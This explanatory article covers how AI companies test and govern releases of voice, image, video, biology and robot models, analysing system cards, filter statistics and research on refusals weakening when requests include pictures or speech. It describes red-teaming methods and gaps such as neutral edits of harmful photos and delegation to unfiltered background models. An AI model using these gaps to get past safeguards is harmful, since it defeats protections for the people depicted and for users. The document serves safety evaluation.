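# Testing and governing releases of voice, image, video and other non-chat AI models

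## Kinds of non-chat models and how companies release them

Non-chat AI models mainly produce something other than typed conversation, such as speech, images, video, DNA or protein sequences, or robot movements. The large AI companies release them several times a year, alongside their chat systems. For each release, company staff and outside testers try to find out what harm the model could do, and the company decides which filters to use, how to mark the output as AI-made, and who gets access. Most of the methods for doing this were developed for text chat, and they work better for some non-chat models than for others.

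### What the models put out

Speech models differ in how they turn a user's speech into a spoken reply, which matters for testing them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three designs. The original ChatGPT Voice used one model to turn the user's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third model to read the reply aloud. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, used a single model but waited for the user to stop speaking before it answered. GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode in July 2026, is "full-duplex", meaning that it can take in and produce sound at the same time. Many times a second, it decides whether to speak, wait, interrupt or call a tool. It sends hard questions to a text model in the background while it keeps the conversation going, which is called delegation. The current version, GPT-Live-1.1, recognizes letters and numbers more reliably,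 according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on its release to developers.

The old chain's one safety advantage was that it wrote out the complete reply before speaking it, so an ordinary text filter could check it first. A full-duplex model may already be halfway through speaking a sentence when a safety check flags a problem.

OpenAI's current image model, ChatGPT Images 2.6, generates pictures from written descriptions, edits pictures over several rounds and, new in this version, makes short looping animations. Its predecessor, Images 2.5, was better than earlier versions at keeping people from a user's own photographs recognisable in new settings, which OpenAI advertised as a feature in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). The accompanying safety report, *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, lists heightened realism as a new safety challenge because,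 without safeguards, it would allow more convincing deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events).

Video models now also produce sound. Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash makes clips of three to fifteen seconds with lip-synced dialogue, and users can revise a clip through successive requests (Oberoi, *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, 2026). The previous version was limited to ten seconds. Google cut the price by 30% at the same time, according to its own announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026).

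Biological-sequence models work on strings of letters that stand for the building blocks of DNA or proteins. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released one called Evo 2 in 2025. Evo 2 predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a chat model predicts the next word. Biologists use it to estimate the effect of a mutation and to draft new sequences, which a laboratory has to synthesise before they can do anything.

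Robot models output actions. Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind released on 10 November 2026, is a vision-language-action model. It turns camera images and a plain-language instruction into commands for a robot's joints and hands. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the model as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety outside the laboratory.

Companies other than OpenAI and Google also had image, video or speech products by the end of 2025. xAI had launched Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos with sound, and Microsoft had its own speech and image models, MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Image-1. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had the Seedream image models and Seedance video models. Meta had added Vibes, a feed of AI-made video, to its Meta AI app.

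This variety creates the central difficulty for testing. In a safety test for text chat, someone sends a request, the model writes an answer, and a person or another model judges whether it should have written that answer. With non-chat models, the output can be harmful even when all the words are harmless. "I've lost my phone, can you send money?" is an ordinary sentence, but a scammer can use it with a cloned voice of the listener's daughter. A holiday photograph and a request to change the clothing may each pass a filter alone and together produce a sexual image of a real person. No reviewer can judge a DNA sequence by eye, and a robot that correctly understands "hand me the knife" can still move too fast. Testers therefore have to grade faces, voices, sequences and movements, and for some of these there is much less agreement on what counts as a failure.

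### Scale and pace

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its image models were producing more than 3 billion images a week. Eight weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the figure at 4 billion. OpenAI also reported in July that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT. These are the company's own counts, and the voice figure includes Dictation, so presumably fewer people hold spoken conversations with a voice model.

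OpenAI had eight image and voice launches in about seven months of 2026. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) is dated 21 April. Images 2.5 followed twenty weeks later, on 8 September, and Images 2.6 eight weeks after that, on 4 November. OpenAI released three voice models to developers on 7 May, for conversation, translation and transcription. GPT-Live arrived in ChatGPT on 8 July and reached developers on 10 September. GPT-Live-1.1 reached paying ChatGPT users on 15 October and developers on 20 November, Beijing time.

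Google releases models at a similar pace. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which collects the company's safety reports, has fifteen entries dated 2026 for speech, image, video, music and robot models. Some of those dates mark updates to older reports, so the number of new models is somewhat lower. Robot models are released about as quickly as the others. Version 2.5 came only fifteen weeks after Google announced a model for whole-body control, fine handling and teamwork between robots, which Parada described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026).

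If outside testers had taken three months to plan, run and publish a study of Images 2.5, OpenAI would have released the model's successor before the study came out.

### Four forms of release

A company can release one model in several forms at once, with different safeguards for each. Google put Omni 1.2 Flash into its Gemini chat app, offered it to developers and businesses, and built it into two other products, Flow and Vids.

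Flow, Google's film-making tool, is a standalone product. Google runs the model on its own servers, so it can still filter requests, keep records and close accounts. It can also fit the controls to a single purpose. But the product may have a quite different audience from the chat app. Oberoi noted that making fifteen-second videos in the Gemini app takes a subscription to Google's AI Ultra plan, while Vids offers them at no extra cost, and that Google has not made clear whether free users of Flow get everything the model can do. Testing the model in the chat app therefore does not cover what a free user can reach.

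A model released as a feature inside a chat app usually has the most protection, because the app already has accounts, age settings and a monitoring team. In ChatGPT Voice, for example, users choose among nine predefined voices, and there are safeguards against imitating a real person. If the system detects possibly unsafe speech, it can steer the model to a safer answer, offer a crisis helpline or end the call. Parents can decide whether a teenager may use the feature.

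Developers use models through an API, a programming interface that lets their own software send requests to the company's servers. GPT-Live-1 costs five cents a minute through the API, and Yelp, the business-review company, uses it to answer restaurants' telephones, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). Models used this way keep their safety training, and some of the company's own checks still apply. For the voice models it launched in May, OpenAI ran classifiers (programs that sort content into permitted and prohibited) over live sessions and could halt a conversation, according to *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026). Developers must make clear to callers that they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious, and may add further guardrails.

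Delegation makes the API version harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) explains that when the voice model delegates work to another model, the result reflects that other model's safety training. The card's test scores include delegation as it works in ChatGPT. In the API, developers choose the background model, which may come from another company, and the July scores do not cover that combination. Developers are also not strictly limited to the fixed set of voices, because they can apply to OpenAI's sales team for a custom one.

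The last form is downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't filter its output, see how people use it, or take it back. The weights still reflect what training included and left out. Evo 2 is available this way, and the Arc Institute kept the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of Evo 2's training data to make the model less useful for designing them. A determined user can try to undo that with further training. Safety filters can also be downloaded. Google's open family of models, Gemma, includes ShieldGemma, a set of optional safety classifiers that a developer can run beside another model.

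### The model, the system and the words for testing them

Safety reports do not always distinguish between the model and the system. The model is the trained network alone. The system is everything a user interacts with, including the model, the filters, the monitors, the account rules and any other models to which it delegates. A model that readily draws prohibited pictures can be part of a system that almost never shows one, but that protection is lost if someone runs the model without the filters. The first question about any test result is therefore whether it describes the model or the system.

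The filters and monitors together form the safety stack. In OpenAI's description of the stack for Images 2.5, a language model first checks the written request against policy and may refuse it. A separate monitor, trained to reason about both pictures and text, then checks everything that goes into the image generator, including uploaded photographs, and can stop the job. The same monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI also reviews activity afterward. For biological misuse, it combines automated systems with human reviewers and suspends some accounts that show a repeated pattern.

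Companies publish such descriptions, together with test results, in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Google calls its version a model card. A card can cover several models or only a filter. One Google card covers four speech models in the Gemini 3.8 Audio family, and *Deployment safety*, the page that collects OpenAI's cards, lists one for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse.

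Red teaming means that people or programs deliberately try to make a system produce harmful output. Internal and external red teamers tested GPT-Live in several languages with the system-level safeguards switched off, so their findings concern the model itself. They did the first round before the model had any safety training, which gave OpenAI a baseline, and two more as the safeguards improved. The topics included childlike voices, impersonation, and scams.

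An adversarial prompt is a test request written to draw out a prohibited output. OpenAI ran a fixed set of them against the whole Images 2.5 system and counted how many ended with the user seeing a safe picture, a blocked one or an unsafe one. About 1% ended with an unsafe picture in the more precise of the two versions. The company warns that such figures do not measure how often these requests occur in ordinary use. They also do not measure how often the system refuses harmless requests, because every prompt in the set was an attempt to break the rules.

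A filter is measured by its recall, which is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false block rate, which is the share of harmless requests or outputs it stops. A company that reports only recall leaves out the false blocks, which are most of what its users would notice. A stricter filter tends to catch more harmful items but also stop more harmless ones, and at the volumes above, small rates become large counts. As a hypothetical example, suppose people send 4 billion image requests a week, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter has 99% recall and wrongly stops one harmless request in 1,000. It catches 396,000 harmful requests and misses 4,000. It also stops about 4 million harmless ones, roughly ten for every harmful one it catches.

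A frontier safety framework is a company-wide written policy on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do when a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and it requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version of GPT-Live could plausibly count as High when working without delegation. The framework does not track faked faces or cloned voices, which OpenAI handles through its usage policies and safety stack. A voice or image model can therefore be very good at impersonating someone and still stay below every threshold in the framework.

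## Deciding which tests a release needs

A company that releases a non-chat model has usually tested something similar before, often the text model underneath it. Planning the tests mostly means working out which of those earlier results still apply. Reusing results saves the company weeks of repeating tests whose outcome it could have predicted, but if it reuses too many, it may release an image or voice model based on tests that involved no images or voices.

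### From the release to a test list

The first step is to write down exactly what the company will release: the model version and its modes, the filters, the tools the model can use, and the products it will appear in. A change in any of these can change a test result. For ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts in standard mode and in a "thinking" mode, which reasons and can search the web before generating an image. The filters caught 96.1% of the prohibited images in standard mode but only 87.5% in thinking mode. However, thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images before filtering (6.7% of attempts, against 22.0%), so in both modes just under 1% of attempts got a prohibited image past the filters. Testing only one mode would have given roughly the right overall failure rate for the other, partly by luck, but the wrong recall for the filters.

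Products differ too. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, the safeguards in its API are different from those in Codex, its coding product. The labels that identify which end user sent a request do not carry over between APIs, so OpenAI tells developers to send them separately with image and voice requests. Developers can also create a custom GPT-Live voice from a recording, according to OpenAI's prompting guide. The July red teaming found that the model already complied with policy on voice cloning, but that testing took place before developers had this option.

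The next step is to list the types of input the model accepts and the types of output it produces. The documentation is not always clear about this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for an image generator, mentions audio and video inputs in its description but includes only text and images in its formal list. A tester would need to resolve this discrepancy before planning any tests. The combinations of inputs and outputs matter as much as the individual types. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) separates seven combinations for text and images alone, including editing one picture, combining several pictures, and making a series of edits.

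The next step is to list who could be harmed and how. With text chat, that is mainly the user and anyone the user might hurt with the information. An image editor adds the person in the photograph, who may not know it has been uploaded. A voice model adds the person whose voice it imitates, the person who answers the phone, and anyone within earshot. OpenAI organises this step around what has changed since the previous release, which is quick. However, its cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe the same new challenge, more realistic deepfakes, in almost the same words. This approach is also likely to miss any harm the company overlooked last time.

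The last step is to look for an earlier test of each harm with each combination of inputs and outputs that could produce it. If there is one and nothing relevant has changed since, its result can be reused. Every other pairing needs a new test.

### The argument from a tested base model

The usual shortcut is to argue that a model is safe because the company built it on a model it had already tested. That argument holds only if the company tested the base model for the harm in question, the new model is no better at causing that harm, and both the base model's refusals and the filters still work with the new kinds of input and output.

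Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image gives an unusually explicit argument for relying on another model's evaluation. Google built the image model on Gemini 3 Flash, but had evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable model at the time, for severe risks. Google DeepMind reasons that the image model is likely to perform similarly to 3.1 Pro and is therefore unlikely to reach any "critical capability level", the level of a dangerous ability at which Google's framework requires stronger safeguards. Three months earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) had repeated the text model's result without explaining why it should apply to an image generator. The newer card is better because readers can at least examine the inference.

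Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) lists five areas covered by the evaluation: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; and misalignment, which here means reasoning that could help a model evade human control. Gemini 3.1 Pro produces only text, but its results for cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment can reasonably be applied to the image model, since learning to generate images is unlikely to make a smaller model better at hacking than Google's strongest one.

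Of those three areas, Google's case is still weakest on cyberattacks. Google relies on a "safety buffer": it sets an alert threshold below each critical level. If its strongest model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model developed before the next round of tests will reach the critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already crossed the cyber alert threshold, so Google had to rely on additional tests, which put 3.1 Pro below the critical level, and on the claim that the image model performs similarly. In the card, Google does not describe the assessments behind that claim.

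The inference only partly covers the other two areas, biological risk and manipulation. A labelled diagram might help a novice where a paragraph did not, which is why OpenAI tests its image models for biological risk in picture form. Google measured how far the text model could change people's beliefs, but a forged photograph of a politician may persuade people quite differently.

The inference doesn't cover realistic images of real people, sexual images or forged documents, because Google's framework has no critical capability level for them. Google did test the image model against its content policies, using automated evaluations and human red teamers, but it published no results. The card lists six policy areas, including medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. None is specifically about fake pictures of real people, although the rules on harassment and sexual content would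 cover some of them. A reader of the card can conclude that the model probably won't help much with a cyberattack, but can conclude very little about whether it will make compromising images of real people.

### Whether refusals carry over from text

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples, most of which are text. Harmful images and videos are harder to collect, so models that accept images and video usually keep the text model's refusal behavior with little extra training, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). In 2026, many researchers have been studying how well this works.

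*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 972 harmful requests, each in a text version and a version that combined text with a picture. GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.0% of the text versions and 57.0% of the picture versions. For Gemini 3 Flash, the base of Google's image model, refusals fell from 69.0% to 46.9%. The drop doesn't seem to be due to the picture versions being vaguer, because each model, when asked to compare the pairs, judged at least 97% of them to have the same intent. Refusals therefore weakened in the base model when the request included a picture, but the test involved written answers, so it doesn't show how often Google's image model would draw something harmful.

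The same researchers looked inside four open models to find out why. In each model's internal activity, they identified a direction that separates harmful text requests, which the model refuses, from harmless ones. When they pushed the activity for harmless picture requests far enough in that direction, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. With an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the models refused 0% to 18%. So the refusal mechanism still works when there is a picture, but harmful picture requests often fail to trigger it. In one model, Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests landed in the region that leads to refusal, compared with only 43% of harmful picture requests.

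This kind of fault should be repairable. Zhang and colleagues retrained the four models, which then refused 99% of harmful picture requests on average and lost less than 2% of their general usefulness. A company that has made such a repair and measured the result has much better grounds for claiming inherited safety than one that has only tested the text model.

Producing images seems to weaken refusals further. Lee and colleagues tested 15 models on 6,802 cases. GPT-5 gave a harmful result in 6.2% of text-only cases, 26.4% of cases where it made a picture from a written description, 29.0% where it edited a picture, 31.3% where it made a series of edits and 34.8% where it combined several pictures. The comparison among the four image tasks is more reliable than the comparison between text and images, because the image tasks all started from the same list of harmful pictures. The text tasks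 used a different list, so some of the gap between text and images may come from the choice of harms.

*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study for image editing. It paired 660 pictures, half of them harmful, with nine instructions each. Some instructions were neutral ("improve the image quality"), some asked the system to obscure sensitive content, and some had a harmful purpose. The Gemini and GPT image systems refused 87.1% and 81.6%, respectively, of the instructions with a harmful purpose. When the instruction was neutral and only the picture was harmful, they refused 24.2% and 22.4%. When the instruction had a harmful purpose, the refusal rates for harmless and harmful pictures differed by no more than half a percentage point.

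Whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph is debatable, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, because a news editor might reasonably ask for that. They also counted refusals without judging the finished pictures, and they used older and cheaper models than the current ones. OpenAI has since described a check in Images 2.5 that analyses the uploaded picture and the instruction together, but it gives no separate figures for that check. The general pattern also appears in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), which reports that most models that handle both text and images are safer when the words and the picture are both harmful than when only the picture is.

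The results for speech are more mixed. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight speech models on matched text and audio and found that they were still good at refusing plainly harmful requests when these were spoken. Gemini 3 Pro even refused more often in clear speech than in English text (92.1% against 82.5%). But it disclosed account numbers and similar secrets in about 80% of spoken cases, compared with 23.9% of text cases. Models also tended to miss risks that were audible only in the voice. When a child asked a question such as how to use a power drill, the best model took the speaker's age into account about half the time. Text models did so in 92.5% of cases when the prompt stated that the speaker was a child.

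Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results about refusals in *RedVox*. Using real voices in five languages, they found that most open models gave harmful or borderline answers more often when the request came with audio, even silence or background noise, and more often still when someone spoke the harmful part aloud. Their results may differ from those of Wang's group because they tested mostly different models and counted borderline answers about stereotypes. They also reviewed the documentation of 38 speech models, of which only 11 reported safety tests and named the languages used.

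Even a model that recognises danger in both writing and speech may respond less fully when it speaks. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) suggests that a written reply to someone in distress can acknowledge the feeling, name the risk and say what to do, whereas a spoken reply has to be short and may leave something out.

These studies suggest that results from text tests are some evidence about a new model when the words alone make a request harmful, but very weak evidence when the harm depends on a picture or a voice.

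### Inheritance through delegation

OpenAI made a different inheritance argument for GPT-Live. It judged the voice models alone to be below "High" and relied on the text model's safeguards for work they delegate to it. OpenAI considered the cyber risk small because the voice models could not run code and had few tools of their own. It promised to reassess the safeguards before adding more tools. It ran no tests for AI self-improvement because the voice models had scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking, a text model, on several measures of intelligence.

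This argument is fairly strong within ChatGPT, because OpenAI controls both models and its monitors can end a call. It still depends on the assumption that the text model receives enough of the conversation to recognise a dangerous request. OpenAI's content tests included delegation and so tested that assumption to some extent, but its judgement about severe risk did not test it.

The developer interface works differently. OpenAI's guide to delegation describes two modes. In the first, GPT-Live passes work to an OpenAI model that the developer chooses and can give tools for running code or operating a computer. In the second, the developer's own application receives the work and can send it to any model, agent or service. If the background model comes from another company, the system doesn't inherit the safeguards of OpenAI's text models. It then relies on the voice model's own training,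 any checks that OpenAI runs on the live session, and whatever safeguards the other company has built.

The protection can fail when GPT-Live hands work to the developer's application. The signal it sends doesn't include the task itself, so the application has to reconstruct the request from a transcript. The transcript may contain mistakes and doesn't record how the speaker sounded, so a background model that reads only the transcript can't tell that the speaker is a child. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest that adding that fact in words would restore much of the protection.

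GPT-Live can also fail when it relays results, because OpenAI trained it to paraphrase aloud what the application returns. If that includes dangerous instructions from an unfiltered model, GPT-Live may not refuse to read them out. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-Live, but the models they did test refused much less often when a harmful instruction arrived in a tool's output than when it came from the user. An application that notices a problem can tell GPT-Live to stop talking about it, but has to block the background work separately.

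The developer who chooses the background model should therefore test it together with the voice model. OpenAI could make this easier by testing GPT-Live with a helpful-only model (a test version without refusal training) as the background model. The result would show how much protection the voice model provides on its own.

### When reusing results makes sense

Companies have good reasons to reuse test results from earlier models. Launches are often only weeks apart, and a full round of expert testing for each would take specialists away from the releases that changed most. Reuse can also be accurate when models are closely related. On the same adversarial prompts, 1.64% ended with an unsafe picture in Images 2.0, compared with 1.09% and 1.41% in the two versions of Images 2.5, and OpenAI found neither difference statistically significant. The old figure would have been roughly right for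 the new models, although OpenAI knows this only because it repeated the test.

Reusing earlier results saves the most when a test is expensive, so it makes most sense to reuse those results and rerun the cheaper tests. Yang and colleagues put nearly 24,000 editing requests through four systems automatically, so a large company can afford to repeat a test like that for almost every release. Tests that need biologists or recorded human voices are much more expensive. Savoldi's group needed 52 volunteers to record harmful requests, and only half of them agreed to let the recordings be published.

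Reusing an earlier test's results is reasonable if that test covered the same harm with the same kinds of input and output, the filters and settings have not changed, and the new model is no more capable of causing the harm. Checking the last condition requires at least a quick measurement. A small sample can reveal a large drop in safety but not a modest one. If 300 test prompts produce no failures, the true failure rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

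### An example: adding image editing to a chat model

Suppose a company has a chat model that can read uploaded photographs but answers only in text. The company now adds an image editor, built on the same model, to its app for adults and teenagers. The chat model and its filters do not change. The company has recent test results for harmful text requests, questions about photographs, and severe risks.

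The editor takes text and one or more photographs and produces a picture, which users can edit again. The people newly at risk are mainly those in the photographs and anyone a fake picture might deceive. Very little of the earlier testing covers them, as the resulting list shows.

| Test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in ordinary chat | Reuse | The chat model and its filters have not changed. |
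| Ability to help with cyberattacks or AI research | Reuse after a quick capability check | The editor cannot run code. New tools would reopen the question. |
| Sexual or otherwise compromising images of real people, and any sexual images of children | New, before all others | The text-only product could not make them, and the harm is severe. |
| Harmful instruction with a harmless photograph | New | Text refusals should help, but Lee and colleagues found them weaker when the output is an image. |
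| Neutral instruction with a harmful photograph | New | The systems that Yang and colleagues tested refused fewer than a quarter of these. |
| Instruction and photograph that are harmful only together | New | Filters that check each one separately may pass both. |
| Several photographs combined, or several edits in a row | New | GPT-5 failed more often on these than when drawing from a description. |
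| Harmful words inside an uploaded photograph | New | A filter on typed instructions does not see them. |
| Dangerous biological instructions as diagrams | New | The earlier tests graded only written answers. |
| Ordinary edits, and requests to blur or hide something | New | Yang and colleagues found that about a fifth of requests to obscure harmful content failed. These are false blocks. |
| Marks that identify the picture as AI-edited | New | The company's text replies carried no such marks. |

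Only two of the eleven lines rely on old results, even though the company built the editor on a model it had tested thoroughly. For the next minor version, automated reruns could be enough for most of the list. If the company later offers the editor through an API, it should go through the whole list again, because the app's age settings and account controls may not apply there.

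## Testing image and video generators for prohibited content

Most of the new tests in the image-editor example are content tests, which measure how often a generator shows someone a picture or clip that the company's rules prohibit. Testers spell out the rules, collect harmful and harmless prompts, generate outputs, grade them and run the filters. They then count how often the filters miss prohibited content and how often they block harmless content.

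### Rules and prompts

In its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI reports results for eight policy areas: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, politics, abuse, and wrongdoing. A ninth, mixed group includes religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. Sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, and dangerous biological instructions, need separate tests. Deciding what belongs under each heading is the hard part. A rule on violence has to distinguish a painting of a battle from a realistic picture of a mob beating a named politician, and a rule on self-harm has to allow a poster advertising a crisis line. OpenAI says it has moved from matching content against a list of topics towards judging the real risk of harm. That should let more harmless pictures through, but graders have to use more judgement.

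Headings like these mostly describe what a picture shows. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FVH-Bench*, argue that testers should also ask what a picture lets someone do. Their examples include a cheerful cartoon poster that gives unsafe advice about medicines and a forged record that makes a false claim believable, neither of which contains anything violent or sexual. They list five such uses: guiding a harmful act, fabricating evidence, faking an app or website, imitating an official or professional source, and making a harmful message persuasive. A company could check its policy against that list before writing any prompts.

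Adversarial prompts can come from people or from other models. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes testing a video generator with thousands of prompts from red teaming. Zhu and colleagues split the work of writing prompts among several copies of GPT-5.4. One looked for gaps in coverage, one invented a scenario, one wrote the prompt and one reviewed it. Five people then read each surviving prompt, and at least four had to approve it, which left 669 prompts.

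Testers should not measure filters with the same prompts they used to adjust them. OpenAI used the red teamers' findings on Sora 2 to tune its prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds, and it also took its test prompts from red teaming. The Sora 2 system card does not state whether OpenAI kept the two sets apart. If the two sets overlapped, the results are probably better than they would be on new prompts.

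Harmless prompts need to be chosen as carefully as harmful ones. Almost any filter will pass landscapes and birthday cards, so testing with those reveals very little. Zhu and colleagues tested filters on 200 harmless pictures of the same kinds as the harmful ones, such as diagrams, records and app screens, which is a much better test of whether a filter can tell a safety poster from a dangerous one.

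### Running the generator and the filters

Testers next decide whether to run the model alone or the whole system. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) tested seven image models with the external filters switched off, using five sets of unsafe prompts and collecting 82,880 image-text pairs. A helpful-only model is useful for testing the filters because it produces many harmful outputs that the released model would rarely make.

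Of the three checks in the safety stack, the request check uses the least compute, because refusing a request avoids generating the image. However, it has to predict from the words what the model will draw. OpenAI used trained classifiers for this check in Images 2.0 and switched to language models in Images 2.5.

The upload check can stop a photograph that is prohibited in itself, but it should pass an ordinary picture of a colleague, whatever the user plans to do with it. Images 2.5 therefore also checks the photograph and the instruction together.

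The output check uses the best evidence of the three because it examines exactly what the user would see. But it runs only after the company has paid to generate the picture and the user has waited for it. The picture alone also doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to appear.

Testers can measure each safety layer separately by letting the generator fulfill every request, then recording which checks would have blocked each prohibited image. OpenAI did this for the request and output checks in Images 2.0.

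### The arithmetic of the Images 2.0 test

OpenAI used the consensus of ten judgements from an AI grader to label which pictures broke its policy. It then counted how many of those pictures each check caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
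| Caught by the request check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either check (recall) | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The last row is the share of pictures that were prohibited multiplied by the share of prohibited pictures that the filters missed. That is 22.0% times 3.9% for standard mode and 6.7% times 12.5% for thinking mode. The share of prohibited pictures was about a third as large in thinking mode, but the filters missed about three times as large a share of them, so the products are nearly equal.

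OpenAI says the number is smaller because the model was trained, in thinking mode, to turn harmful requests into safe pictures. That probably also explains the lower recall. A well-trained model handles the most obvious requests, which are also the easiest for filters to catch, so the filters are left with subtler ones. The request check's recall fell much further than the output check's, which fits this explanation.

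Recall is therefore a poor way to compare two systems, because a company could raise it by releasing a model that draws more blatantly prohibited pictures. The share of all attempts that end with a prohibited picture is more useful if both systems faced the same prompts.

The table also shows that the output check alone would have let through 87 prohibited pictures in standard mode and 107 in thinking mode, compared with 27 and 58 with both checks. If the two checks made mistakes independently, both would have missed about 20 pictures in standard mode. They both missed 27, so they may share a few weaknesses.

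The two columns have different totals because thinking mode made so few prohibited pictures on the first run that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to measure recall more accurately. On average, each prompt produced a little over two pictures. Repeats are less informative than new prompts, because a prompt that gets past the filters once will probably do so again. Even if every picture counted as an independent trial, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, at about 0.57% to 1.26% for standard mode and 0.63% to 1.08% for thinking mode, so the test gives no real reason to call either mode safer.

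### How far to trust the grader

All of these figures depend on which pictures the grader judged to be prohibited. Taking ten judgements reduces random errors, but if the grader doesn't recognise an extremist symbol, it will probably miss it all ten times. The filters may well miss it too, because OpenAI's output check is also an AI model applying OpenAI's policy.

Errors of this kind can matter a great deal when the failure rate is low. The grader passed 2,427 pictures in standard mode. If 1% of those were prohibited and the filters missed all of them, the number getting through would rise from 27 to about 51, nearly doubling the failure rate. A company can check for such errors by having people grade a random sample of the pictures that both the grader and the filters passed.

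Zhu and colleagues compared their automated graders with people. They averaged the scores of three models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3) and had three people rate each of 300 pictures on the same five-point scales. The automated and human scores differed by 0.20 to 0.35 points on average, and their rankings correlated at 0.89 to 0.94. That is close enough to rank generators, but less reassuring for yes-or-no decisions about borderline pictures, where a third of a point could change the answer. The task was also easier than a company's grader would face, because the models' instructions named the harm to look for.

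OpenAI published no such comparison for its image grader in the Images 2.0 or Images 2.5 card, though it acknowledges in the Images 2.5 card that automated labels may contain errors.

### Images 2.5 and the limits of small samples

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 on the same prompts, so it could compare them with a McNemar test, which sets aside the prompts where two models had the same outcome and checks whether the rest favour one model more than chance would explain. The test found no statistically significant difference in the rate of unsafe pictures, either overall or in any policy area. The rates were 1.09% for the Sunburst version of Images 2.5, 1.41% for the Flare version, and 1.64% for Images 2.0.

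Sunburst's failure rate was still a third lower than that of Images 2.0, and the improvement may be real. Because failures are so rare, a tester would need roughly 7,000 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.64% to 1.09%, or fewer if the two models tended to fail on the same prompts.

Overall, the results of adversarial requests improved measurably, with more ending in an acceptable picture and fewer in a block. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without correcting for their number, so about three would look significant by chance. Twelve looked significant, all showing either more acceptable pictures or fewer blocks. These are not twelve separate findings, because a rise in acceptable pictures usually means a fall in blocks.

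The results by policy area are less precise than they look. For extremism, both new versions had an unsafe rate of 0.00%, against 2.56% for Images 2.0. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but judging from the percentages, it was probably 39 or a multiple of 39. For Images 2.0, 76.9% safe, 20.5% blocked and 2.56% unsafe match 30, 8 and 1 out of 39. For the new versions, 84.6% and 15.4% match 33 and 6.

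If a test of *n* prompts produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This bound is 7.4% for 39 prompts and 3.8% for 78. So the true rate for extremism could be higher than the 2.56% measured for Images 2.0, and the apparent improvement may come from a difference of one picture.

Results were similar for wrongdoing, the category with the highest unsafe rates. The rates for Sunburst, Flare and Images 2.0 were 2.86%, 3.27% and 2.45%, which match 7, 8 and 6 failures out of 245. OpenAI is right not to treat a difference of one or two failures as a decline.

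How much the protection depends on filters varies greatly by policy area. With political prompts, Sunburst itself produced a safe picture 90.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 9.2%. With sexual prompts, it produced a safe picture only 10.4% of the time, and the filters blocked 89.1%. The unsafe rates were almost the same, at 0.35% and 0.52%, but a fault in the filters would matter far more for sexual content.

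The results for Images 2.0 also show why rates from different cards shouldn't be compared. Its unsafe rate in April was 0.87% in standard mode and 0.84% in thinking mode, but in September, as the baseline for Images 2.5, it was 1.64%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which may come from changes to the prompts, the grader, the filters or several of these. The new model, Sunburst, did slightly better than Images 2.0 in the direct comparison, but its 1.09% would look worse against the April figures. Images 2.6 has a separate card, so its rates call for the same caution.

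### From a test rate to real use

The 1.09% rate of unsafe images comes from a test that used adversarial prompts, which hardly any ordinary requests resemble. Multiplying that rate by OpenAI's 4 billion images a week therefore gives a meaningless figure of about 44 million unsafe images.

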